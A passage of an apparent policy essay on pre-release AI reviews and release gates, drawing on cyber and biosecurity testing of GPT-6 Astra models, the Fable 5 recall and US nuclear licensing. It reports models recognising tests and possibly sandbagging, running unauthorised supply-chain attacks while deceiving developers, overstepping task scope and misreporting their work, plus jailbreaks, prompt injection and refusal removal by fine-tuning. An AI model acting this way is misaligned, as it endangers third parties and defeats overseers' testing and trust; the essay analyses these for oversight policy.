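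CAISI already does some of this work voluntarily, and a presidential order of June 2026 also deals with early government access. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that every major US frontier developer was taking part and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers far too small, and he wants at least $100 million a year.

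### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, after several outside groups had tested it. One was SecureBio, which works on biological risks. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions, close to what it planned to launch, on 6 November. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, so it had 18 days in all, including a week with the updated versions.

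SecureBio tested the same model with different safeguards. A version without biological safeguards showed what the model could do for someone who got past all of them. Another version had no classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers, so testers could see whether the model itself refused. The versions with full safeguards showed what the public would get.

This arrangement exposed a weakness that ordinary use would have hidden. When SecureBio asked for help with evading biosecurity screening, an early version without classifiers rarely refused. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so the flaw would have mattered only if the classifiers failed. Still, the review served the purpose of a release gate, because after SecureBio reported the flaw, OpenAI supplied an updated version before launch that refused every such request.

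AISI tested the model's hacking ability on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to take administrative control of the research department's computers and gave them no other guidance.

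| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released the two Astra models 11 weeks apart, and the cost of a successful attack fell by about 60 per cent from the first to the second. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

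AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe what the public can do. AISI also notes that no security staff were defending the network and that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI will test future models from both outside and inside the network. The result is strong evidence that the models can attack a network once they are inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can get in.

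Such findings can lead a developer to retrain the model, strengthen its filters, limit access or delay the launch. According to RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra зламала найскладніший кібертест британського уряду*, OpenAI told the press that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that OpenAI had applied stricter cyber safeguards at launch, with extra checks for wider access. AISI could not have blocked the release, because it is a research organisation and does not license models. Its results became public on 1 December, two weeks after the model went on sale.

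### What a short review can miss

Reviewers are unlikely to see rare failures. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI tested it in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). If a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing at least one case in 54,000 tasks is 1 − e^(−0.54), or about 42 per cent. If customers then gave the model ten million tasks a day, the model would cause such harm about 100 times a day.

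Determined attackers create a similar problem, because they can keep trying. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23 per cent. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of 18. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would still have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

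Even specialists can underestimate a model. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI now regards even its latest results as a minimum for what the models can do. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve its performance, and customers can supply all three.

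Expert reviewers may disagree about a model's capabilities. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the conflicting assessments in OpenAI's report on the model. One outside group found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. AISI put the model at the frontier for hacking, while the security company Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. A licensing authority would have to choose between such findings, probably within days.

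Some flaws appear only when a model becomes part of a product. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user, and then tested the released version. It found two new security flaws that it thought attackers couldn't use, until it combined them with a way to hijack the agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control any computer the agent was using. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, but it found the flaws by continuing to test the released product. CAISI's agreements with developers now provide for assessments both before and after release.

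The product also keeps changing after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by 29 September it had added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day without supervision can do things that a chatbot can't, even if the weights are identical. Approved customers can also get versions that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on their own examples, changes the weights and can weaken the refusals that reviewers measured. A pre-release review requirement therefore needs a rule for which later changes trigger a new review. Such a rule works only while the developer controls the model, which it no longer does once it has published the weights.

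### Models that recognise a test

A dangerous model could also pass a review by behaving well only while it is being tested. It would first have to recognise the test, and models are fairly good at this. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real example, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

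Gemini 2.5 Pro is old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz already considered highly aware of them. OpenAI also clarified in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it counts a model as thinking about its graders only when the model writes the thought down in its reasoning, so its figures would not include cases where a model notices without writing it down.

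Recognising a test distorts the results only if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it, but only when researchers pushed it to evade them. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back in its biology tests without being told to. The conflicting scores are consistent with that suspicion, but they would also be expected when several groups use different tests.

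AISI's other evaluation of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a review's findings can depend on the test. Before the model's release, AISI gave it a security task in a simulated internet and watched whether it attacked software outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that it completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers. It often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

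OpenAI's own test ranked the models the other way round. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two tests used different tasks and instructions, so both results may be correct. AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its result. This could have raised or lowered the figure, since a model that suspects a simulation might behave better for the examiners or attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real. A regulator who had seen only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was more likely to overstep.

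OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card when it released the model. It relied on safeguards designed to block such attacks, and AISI had switched those safeguards off for the test. OpenAI itself judged that it could rely on them, and that judgement may be sound.

Reviewers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 coding tasks, or from past incidents, as AISI recommends. Neither approach helps much with kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and AISI calls finding them an urgent and open technical question.

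### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less likely to give up on a task, but it reported its own actions less accurately and sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

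This is good evidence for a release gate. The faults were in the model's behavior, which nobody could have measured before the model existed, and OpenAI did not know what had caused them. A review before training might have approved the same plan. OpenAI stopped without an order from a regulator, though it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations that OpenAI did not name. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent that asks permission at every step is safe but not very useful, so somebody has to decide how much overstepping is acceptable.

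OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. The company said the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new fault may be much milder, but OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied the same standard both times.

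The decision also left most of OpenAI's investment intact. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the company hoped to build future GPT-6 models from GPT-6.1's base model, the product of pretraining. Being able to reuse a base model makes it cheaper for a company to refuse a release, and so perhaps more likely. But refusing at this stage keeps a product off the market, while the company can still use the abilities it paid for in pretraining in its next attempt.

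## Which steps can be undone, and should gates stand before those that cannot?

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back in September and could still have released it a month later. If it had published the weights, it could never have taken them back. This difference suggests that the harder a step is to undo, the more proof the developer should have to give before taking it.

The principle comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone wants to develop when nobody knows how valuable it is in its natural state. The owner can always build later but cannot restore the wilderness after building. As long as people expect to learn more about the land's value, preserving it deserves some extra weight, which economists call quasi-option value, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk.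 A reading list from the Maxwell School at Syracuse University summarizes the result as a reason to convert such land more slowly. It also lists a 1974 paper by Henry on what he called the irreversibility effect.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, apply similar thinking to AI in *Radical Optionality*. They start from an apparent dilemma in which too much regulation could forfeit AI's benefits and too little could be disastrous. Keeping options open appeals to people on both sides because they don't have to agree now about how dangerous AI will be.

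Ecologists can keep studying a wilderness valley that nobody builds in, but people learn about an AI model mainly by training, testing and using it. For AI, the principle therefore favours taking small steps that the developer can reverse and checking the results after each one.

### What the option to refuse is worth

An invented example shows how much the timing of a decision can matter. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and releasing it brings $5 billion in benefits. Release is also equally likely to cause $1 billion or $9 billion in harm, and testing the finished model reveals which.

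If the developer commits to release before training, the expected harm is $5 billion, and the project is worth 5 − 5 − 1 = −$1 billion. If it decides after testing, it releases only the safer model, and the project is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) − 1 = +$1 billion. The option to refuse release is therefore worth $2 billion. Forbidding the training run would give zero, which is better than committing in advance but worse than deciding after testing. The developer may not have to pay for the harm, in which case it would profit from releasing either model. That is a reason to have a gate instead of relying on the developer's prudence.

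The calculation assumes that refusing to release the dangerous model prevents its harm. But thieves could take the weights, or the model could escape during a test. If the harm occurs anyway with probability q, the plan loses another 0.5 × 9 × q, or 4.5q, and is worth 1 − 4.5q. That is negative when q exceeds about 22 per cent, in which case it would be better not to train the model.

However, a regulator could require better security instead of forbidding the run. At q = 30 per cent, the plan is worth −$0.35 billion. If better security cut q to 10 per cent, the plan would be worth $0.55 billion before paying for the security, so the run would be worthwhile if the security cost less than that.

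The size of the worst harm matters just as much. If the dangerous model would cause $90 billion of harm instead of $9 billion, the break-even probability falls from 22 per cent to about 2 per cent. This explains much of the disagreement between people who would accept a release gate alone and people who want a training gate. They may agree about how often containment fails but expect harms of very different sizes.

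### What stopping would undo at each stage

METR compared the stages by asking what risk would remain if the developer stopped. Taking a model offline ends misuse by outside customers, and ending internal use ends the risks of that use. But after a training run stops, the developer still has weights that someone could steal, so METR called training "much less reversible" than internal use or public release.

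A developer could remove the risk by deleting the weights, provided nobody had copied them. Training can be undone in this way only while the company keeps the weights secure, and few companies would willingly destroy a model that cost a billion dollars.

| Stage | What stopping ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The project | Findings from experiments |
| Pretraining and RL phase | Further gains in ability | Weights that thieves could take, and knowledge of the methods that worked |
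| Testing | New attempts to break out | Any damage to outside systems |
| Internal use | Staff access | Code and research the model produced, including any contribution to its successor |
| Hosted release | New requests | Answers that users saved, and what they learned from them |
| Weight release | Downloads from the developer's own site | Every existing copy and every altered version |

Nobody can take back knowledge of a method once it has spread. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk to one another, and a successful product shows competitors that something is possible even if its maker explains nothing. The first reasoning models, for example, showed rivals that the approach worked. In principle, a training gate could delay such a discovery, while a release gate would probably come too late. But a training gate would also delay findings about safety, and researchers make many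 discoveries in experiments too small for the gate to cover.

Internal use can be partly undone. A company can revoke access within minutes, but it may not be able to trace everything the model wrote. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help build the next one would preserve the developer's options during the wait.

Besides whether a step can be undone, a regulator has to consider how much harm it could do and how quickly someone could stop that harm. Publishing the weights of a small, weak model is permanent, but it may harm nobody. A model that a developer could switch off at any moment might do enormous damage in the hour before anyone noticed.

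### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a step that nobody can undo. After publication, the developer doesn't know who has copied the weights or where the copies are. A government could order websites to remove them, but that would not affect copies on private computers or in other countries. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, compare publishing a model to exporting advanced chips, because policymakers may be unable to fix either decision afterwards.

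The developer also loses the ability to fix every copy of the model. A developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards can update them for every user at once. With an open model, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the flawed one can keep using it.

Many safeguards run on the developer's systems and are never handed to the user. Anthropic relied on safeguards to offer one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted security partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards that separate them, which include training the model to decline dangerous requests and running classifiers on requests and answers. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone could have run the model without the classifiers.

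The refusals would remain in the weights, but users could remove them by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies with requests it normally refuses. Developers use a similar method to teach refusals. Removing them takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed for pretraining because the model already has the underlying abilities. A reviewer therefore has to test a published model without its safeguards to learn what it could do for a determined attacker.

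Leicht and Phillips-Robins recognise that this could set a prohibitively high standard for open models. They want CAISI to start developing evaluations now, on the assumption that the safeguards will fail. Without these evaluations, they expect national security agencies to persuade political leaders that a ban is the only choice the next time an open model causes alarm. They are also wary of licensing, because an arbitrary process with unknown standards could damage the industry without making anyone much safer.

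The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access to AI models leaves control with a few powerful companies and reduces transparency, competition and individual agency. When a model's weights are openly released, people can examine it without the developer's permission, adapt it to their own needs and keep their data on their own computers. They can also continue using it after the company goes bankrupt or a government changes its mind. Many users want open models because nobody can take them away, which is also what worries regulators.

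Defenders of open release can also argue that if attackers already have an equally capable model, withholding another one does little good and denies it to everyone else. This argument is strong for models well behind the frontier but weak for the first open model with a dangerous new ability.

The economics of irreversible choice offers a partial compromise, because a developer that waits can still publish a model's weights later. Before Mythos became widely available, organisations such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and repair flaws in their software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think defenders may have needed only a few weeks. If developers delayed releasing weights for a similar period, defenders could use a hosted version first.

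Waiting a few weeks would leave the public almost as exposed to biological weapons, because developing vaccines, stockpiling equipment and building resilient infrastructure take far longer than patching a program. If a few companies used the delay to secure a lasting advantage over everyone else, that might also be hard to undo. People who fear concentrated power and people who fear misuse can both argue that the harm they fear is irreversible, but they disagree about which would be harder to undo.

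### How reversible is a hosted release?

A hosted release looks much safer on this reasoning. In the example above, suppose nobody tests the model before release, but the developer can withdraw it after a tenth of the benefit and harm has occurred, when everyone knows which kind of model it is. The safer model stays online and gains $4 billion, while the dangerous one loses $0.4 billion before withdrawal. The project is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 = +$0.8 billion, nearly as much as with perfect testing. If the developer published the weights without testing, the project would be worth −$1 billion. The advantage of hosting depends on the harm building up gradually and ending when the model goes offline.

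The US government tried this kind of withdrawal with its June 2026 order against Fable 5, which also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Amazon researchers prompted the order with a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

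Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a blogger, ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. He lost access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. That is fast for recalling a commercial product, but an automated attack could do a lot of damage in that time.

Restoring access took much longer. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, more than 100 of them according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, about 19 days after the order.

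The suspension disrupted customers who had adopted the models only days earlier. The software company Notion told users in a status notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Notion* (2026), that their agents would switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Having this fallback made the disruption a small inconvenience. Security teams had more to lose, because Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked the government to lift the ban, complaining that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in access, but their complaint is plausible, since withdrawing a tool affects good users as well as bad ones.

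The shutdown was also only partial. Anthropic had earlier given about 200 organisations a preview version of Mythos. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept that version, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to join the programme. Anthropic did not explain how it chose. Defense One (2026) relayed a report that even the National Security Agency's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos.

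Foreign governments learned that another country could switch off a tool they relied on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A government's power to recall a hosted model therefore gives other governments a reason to prefer open models.

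After the order, Anthropic still had the weights, which could be stolen, and users still had the outputs they had saved. ThakiCloud's *Fable-5-traces* describes a public collection of 4,665 training examples from 60 coding sessions in which Fable 5 worked on real tasks. On 14 June, two days after the shutdown, lordx64 (2026) posted *Qwable-v1*, an open-weight model with about 36 billion parameters trained on Fable 5's outputs. This kind of training, called distillation, can pass on some of the original model's abilities.

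This is weak evidence that Fable 5's abilities passed to the new model. The data came from a narrow set of coding work, and nobody has published formal tests showing that the new model gained much from it. The suspension also cut off the supply of new examples. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days. After a year, people would have saved far more of its output, and far more businesses would have depended on it. A hosted release becomes harder to undo over time, even though the developer can still shut off access.

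Anthropic argued that the recall was unnecessary. It tested several other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product, but it reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government never published the order, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence justified it.

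A delay before release is usually less disruptive than a recall. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the government's concern about hacking also led to a gated rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, which lasted about two weeks. Members of the public waiting for GPT-5.6 had not yet built anything on it, but Fable 5's customers discovered that a government could switch off an important supplier without published criteria or a defined way to get it back.

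De Mooy would set a time limit on any review before release, after which the developer could go ahead. A government that still objected would have to name its legal authority and give its reasons. This is a reasonable default for a hosted model, because the government could still order a withdrawal if it found a danger later, though that would disrupt users. The same default would be a serious mistake for weight release, which is permanent. An agency could allow it just by missing a deadline, so the developer should have to wait for explicit approval.

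## Does approval after the money is spent favour the builder?

The power to refuse a finished model matters only if reviewers are willing to use it. Critics of late approval expect reviewers to give way, because the developer may already have spent a billion dollars and a refusal would waste much of it. US nuclear regulators have faced the same worry since the 1950s, because a company has to pay for nearly all of a reactor before it sells any electricity.

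### A permit to build and a licence to operate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required two approvals for a nuclear reactor. The regulator, then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), first granted a construction permit. Once the company had built the reactor, it applied for an operating licence.

The AEC required less at the first step. An applicant who could not yet supply all the technical details could still get a provisional permit if the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the company would supply them later and could build and run a reactor of that general type at the site without undue risk to the public. Before the reactor could run, the AEC had to find that the final design would adequately protect the public.

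In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether that difference was legal. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of 14 utilities and 7 equipment makers, wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes. The AEC counted about two million people within 30 miles of the site on Lake Erie. The Court described the AEC's safety advisers as "at best noncommittal" about the design. The AEC granted the permit anyway in August 1956, without a public hearing, which the law then allowed.

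Three labour unions challenged the permit. In their petition to the AEC, they argued that building the reactor would lead to its operation and then to injury, because the AEC would not give safety proper weight once the company had spent $45 million. They wanted the AEC to settle the safety question before construction began. In court they added that fear of an accident would lower property values and eliminate jobs even before the reactor ran.

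The unions won at first in the D.C. Circuit's *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960), where two of the three appeals judges held that the AEC had to make its full safety finding at the permit stage. They thought the pressure to let a finished reactor run without adequate assurance would be great and "may be irresistible". They saw some force in the AEC's argument that building while research continued would save several years.

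The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1961. It reasoned that reactors were changing quickly and that engineers might solve a problem during construction that had looked impossible beforehand, so the law let the AEC put off its final finding. The company and the government both conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment when it decided on the licence. The company was building at its own risk and might lose everything. The Court also noted that the AEC would raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each, and it refused to assume that officials would break the law.

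Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. He attributed this partly to the wish to salvage the investment and partly to the regulator's concern for its own reputation, since "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

Neither side could cite earlier contested cases, because this was the first under the Act. The Court relied on what the law required officials to do, while Douglas relied on how he expected them to behave. The nuclear industry had made the opposite complaint about the two steps. In 1954 its witnesses told Congress that a company might build a reactor and then be unable to run it, which would frighten off investors. Congress kept the procedure. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since investors had little to fear if approval was close to automatic.

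The AEC later licensed the reactor, which started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. An unbiased reviewer could have missed the same fault, so the accident does not settle whether the money already spent favoured the builder.

### Finished reactors that had to wait

The Shoreham nuclear plant, on Long Island in New York, is the best-known test of the Court's confidence. The Long Island Power Authority, the public body that later took over the plant, puts the original estimate at $65 million and the final cost at nearly $5.5 billion, and dates completion to 1984. The dispute was over evacuation. In 1983, the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that nobody could safely evacuate the area after an accident, according to Newsday.

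In 1988 the owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, negotiated a deal with the state to close Shoreham in return for tax and rate benefits. It kept pursuing its licence in the meantime, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. In April 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, voted 4 to 0 to let the plant run at full power. Shoreham was the first US plant to be licensed on an emergency plan written by the utility instead of by state and local governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The plant never ran commercially, and it had not gone above a 5 per cent test level when the NRC approved its dismantling in June 1992 (Los Angeles Times, *NRC OKs Plans to Dismantle Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, 1992).

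Both sides can use this case. The regulator approved a finished plant over strong local objections, as Douglas would have predicted, but it would also have done so if it had honestly found the emergency plan adequate. Shoreham was still closed despite the $5.5 billion spent on it. Richard Kessel, who chaired the Long Island Power Authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated if the state had not made its deal. The people who stopped it were free to consider the money, and they found a way to share the loss.

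That loss weakens the Court's argument. According to Newsday, the agreement left electricity customers paying most of the cost, which had grown to $6 billion by 1994. A company that can pass on its losses is not really building at its own risk, so the threat of refusal deters it less.

The owners of Seabrook 1, a nuclear reactor in New Hampshire, finished building it in 1986 but did not receive a full-power licence until March 1990, largely because officials in neighbouring Massachusetts would not take part in emergency planning. The main owner went bankrupt during the wait, though the reactor later went into commercial operation. Requiring approval after construction can therefore hurt a builder badly even when approval is granted, and a company that foresees this may lobby hard for a quick decision.

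Owners also sometimes abandon unfinished plants after spending heavily on them. A list in POWER (2018) includes Zimmer, which its owner converted to coal in 1984 when it was 97 per cent complete and had cost $1.6 billion; Midland, which its owner gave up in 1986 after spending $4 billion; and Seabrook's planned second reactor, listed at $800 million. But these were the owners' decisions, and an owner who stops saves the cost of finishing, whereas a regulator who refuses a completed plant saves nothing on construction.

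### Fixing the criteria before construction

In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which covers construction and operation together before the company builds. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC okays fuel loading at new Vogtle unit* notes that all earlier reactors had gone through the two-step process. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out during construction, and the acceptance criteria the results must meet. At the end of construction, the NRC decides whether the plant meets these criteria.

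| Approval | What the company must show | When the NRC decides how safe is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | A reactor of this general type can run at this site without undue risk | Provisionally, before construction |
| Operating licence | The final design protects the public adequately | After construction |
| Combined licence | The complete design and site are safe, then that the finished plant meets the listed criteria | Before construction |

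Vogtle 3, in Georgia, was the first reactor to start up under this process. It had to meet 398 criteria, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*. The operator reported the last of them complete on 29 July 2022, and the NRC (2022) authorised it to load fuel on 3 August. The decision took five days because NRC staff had been inspecting the work and reviewing the operator's notices during construction. The NRC (2023) gave Vogtle 4 the same authorisation the following July.

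This arrangement leaves much less room for Douglas's momentum, because regulators decide what counts as safe years earlier, before billions of dollars depend on the answer. Inspectors must still judge whether a test met its criterion, and an operator can ask to amend its licence during construction. Both Vogtle reactors passed, so they show only that the NRC can approve reactors efficiently.

### The two-step route returns

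US reactor licensing has changed a great deal since a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. As a result, companies are again building before the final safety decision. In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas. According to Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*, this was the third advanced reactor permit that year, and the company will need a separate licence before it loads fuel.

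The attraction is probably the same as in 1956. A company with a new type of reactor can start work before it has finished the design. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the older rules, for both two-step and one-step licensing, mostly suit the large water-cooled reactors already in service. Hogan Lovells reports that a third, optional set of rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC expects Part 53 to let developers complete licensing in stages.

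Another proposal, a draft rule of July 2026, would let companies spend money even earlier. A company could start building parts of a plant that have no significant bearing on safety as soon as the NRC formally accepts its application for review. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) adds that the NRC would redefine "construction" to cover only work that could affect a safety function. The NRC estimated that the whole package could save it and the industry as much as $1.86 billion. Turbine halls and offices are probably harmless in themselves, but they cost money, and a company could have a half-built site before the NRC gives its first approval, not only before its last.

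In a separate proposal for very small reactors, the NRC concluded that the Atomic Energy Act does not allow a blanket licence to build an entire reactor, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The NRC (2026) also decided against a combined licence in that proposal, citing the requirements for inspections and acceptance criteria. Fixing criteria in advance evidently has a drawback when a regulator wants to license many reactors quickly.

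Contested hearings will also have deadlines. A final rule published on 3 November 2026 puts most applications for construction permits and operating licences on an 18-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. A deadline would have helped Seabrook's owners. It may also weaken the regulator, which has been losing staff. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell says that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". A short-staffed agency will find it hard to refuse a licence when it faces a deadline and the plant is already built.

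### Bias, and an effect that needs no bias

Douglas was describing a bias in which officials treat money already spent as a reason to approve. Economists call this money a sunk cost because no decision can recover it. A careful decision-maker ignores it, but doing so also helps the builder.

Suppose a plant would bring benefits worth 5, cause expected harm of 4 and cost 3 to build. Before construction, the project is worth 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, so the regulator should refuse. After construction, the 3 has been spent whatever the regulator decides, so running the plant is worth 5 − 4 = +1, and the regulator should approve. Both decisions are correct, but the second calculation is more favourable to the builder by 3, the amount already spent.

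A company that keeps the benefits and doesn't bear the harm can take advantage of this. It spends 3 and collects 5, so it makes 2 while society as a whole loses 2. It can do this without influencing the regulator, as long as it correctly predicts that the regulator will weigh costs and benefits honestly once the plant is built.

Testing can deter the company from building. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 1 or 7, which still averages 4, and an inspection of the finished plant shows which. The regulator then licenses only the safer plant, so before construction the project is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) − 3 = −1 and still isn't worth building. The company expects to collect only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 after spending 3, so it wouldn't build. The Supreme Court's argument works in this case without a strict first gate, as long as the company believes that the regulator will refuse a dangerous plant. If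 it expects approval whatever the inspection shows, it will build.

Nuclear law limits the second effect by holding plants to a fixed standard. To get an operating licence, a plant must protect the public adequately, and cheap electricity cannot make up for failing to do so. Money already spent should therefore not affect the decision, though it does change the right answer under a test that weighs benefits against harms.

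The US Clean Air Act requires approval before the builder has spent much, whereas the nuclear regulator has to ignore what the builder has already spent. Under section 165, a company needs a permit with emission limits before it can build a major new source of air pollution in an area where the air meets national standards. The limits must reflect the best available control technology, taking cost into account. Designing a power station around its pollution controls costs less than adding them later, so an agency that first saw the station when it was complete might conclude in good faith that the best controls had become too expensive.

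### How much of this applies to a trained model?

Less money is at stake in AI than the argument sometimes implies. Companies rarely publish what a training run cost or what a model earned, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly. But even the billion-dollar run that *Certified Safe* cited as a projection for 2027 would cost less than a fifth of what Shoreham cost.

The effect that occurs even without bias is therefore probably modest at present. It can change the decision only when a model's benefits exceed its expected harm by less than the cost of training. If a run costs $1 billion, and the benefits and harms are both in the tens of billions, few models will fall in that range. The range widens as runs become more expensive, and the effect could matter a great deal if a single run ever cost as much as a nuclear plant.

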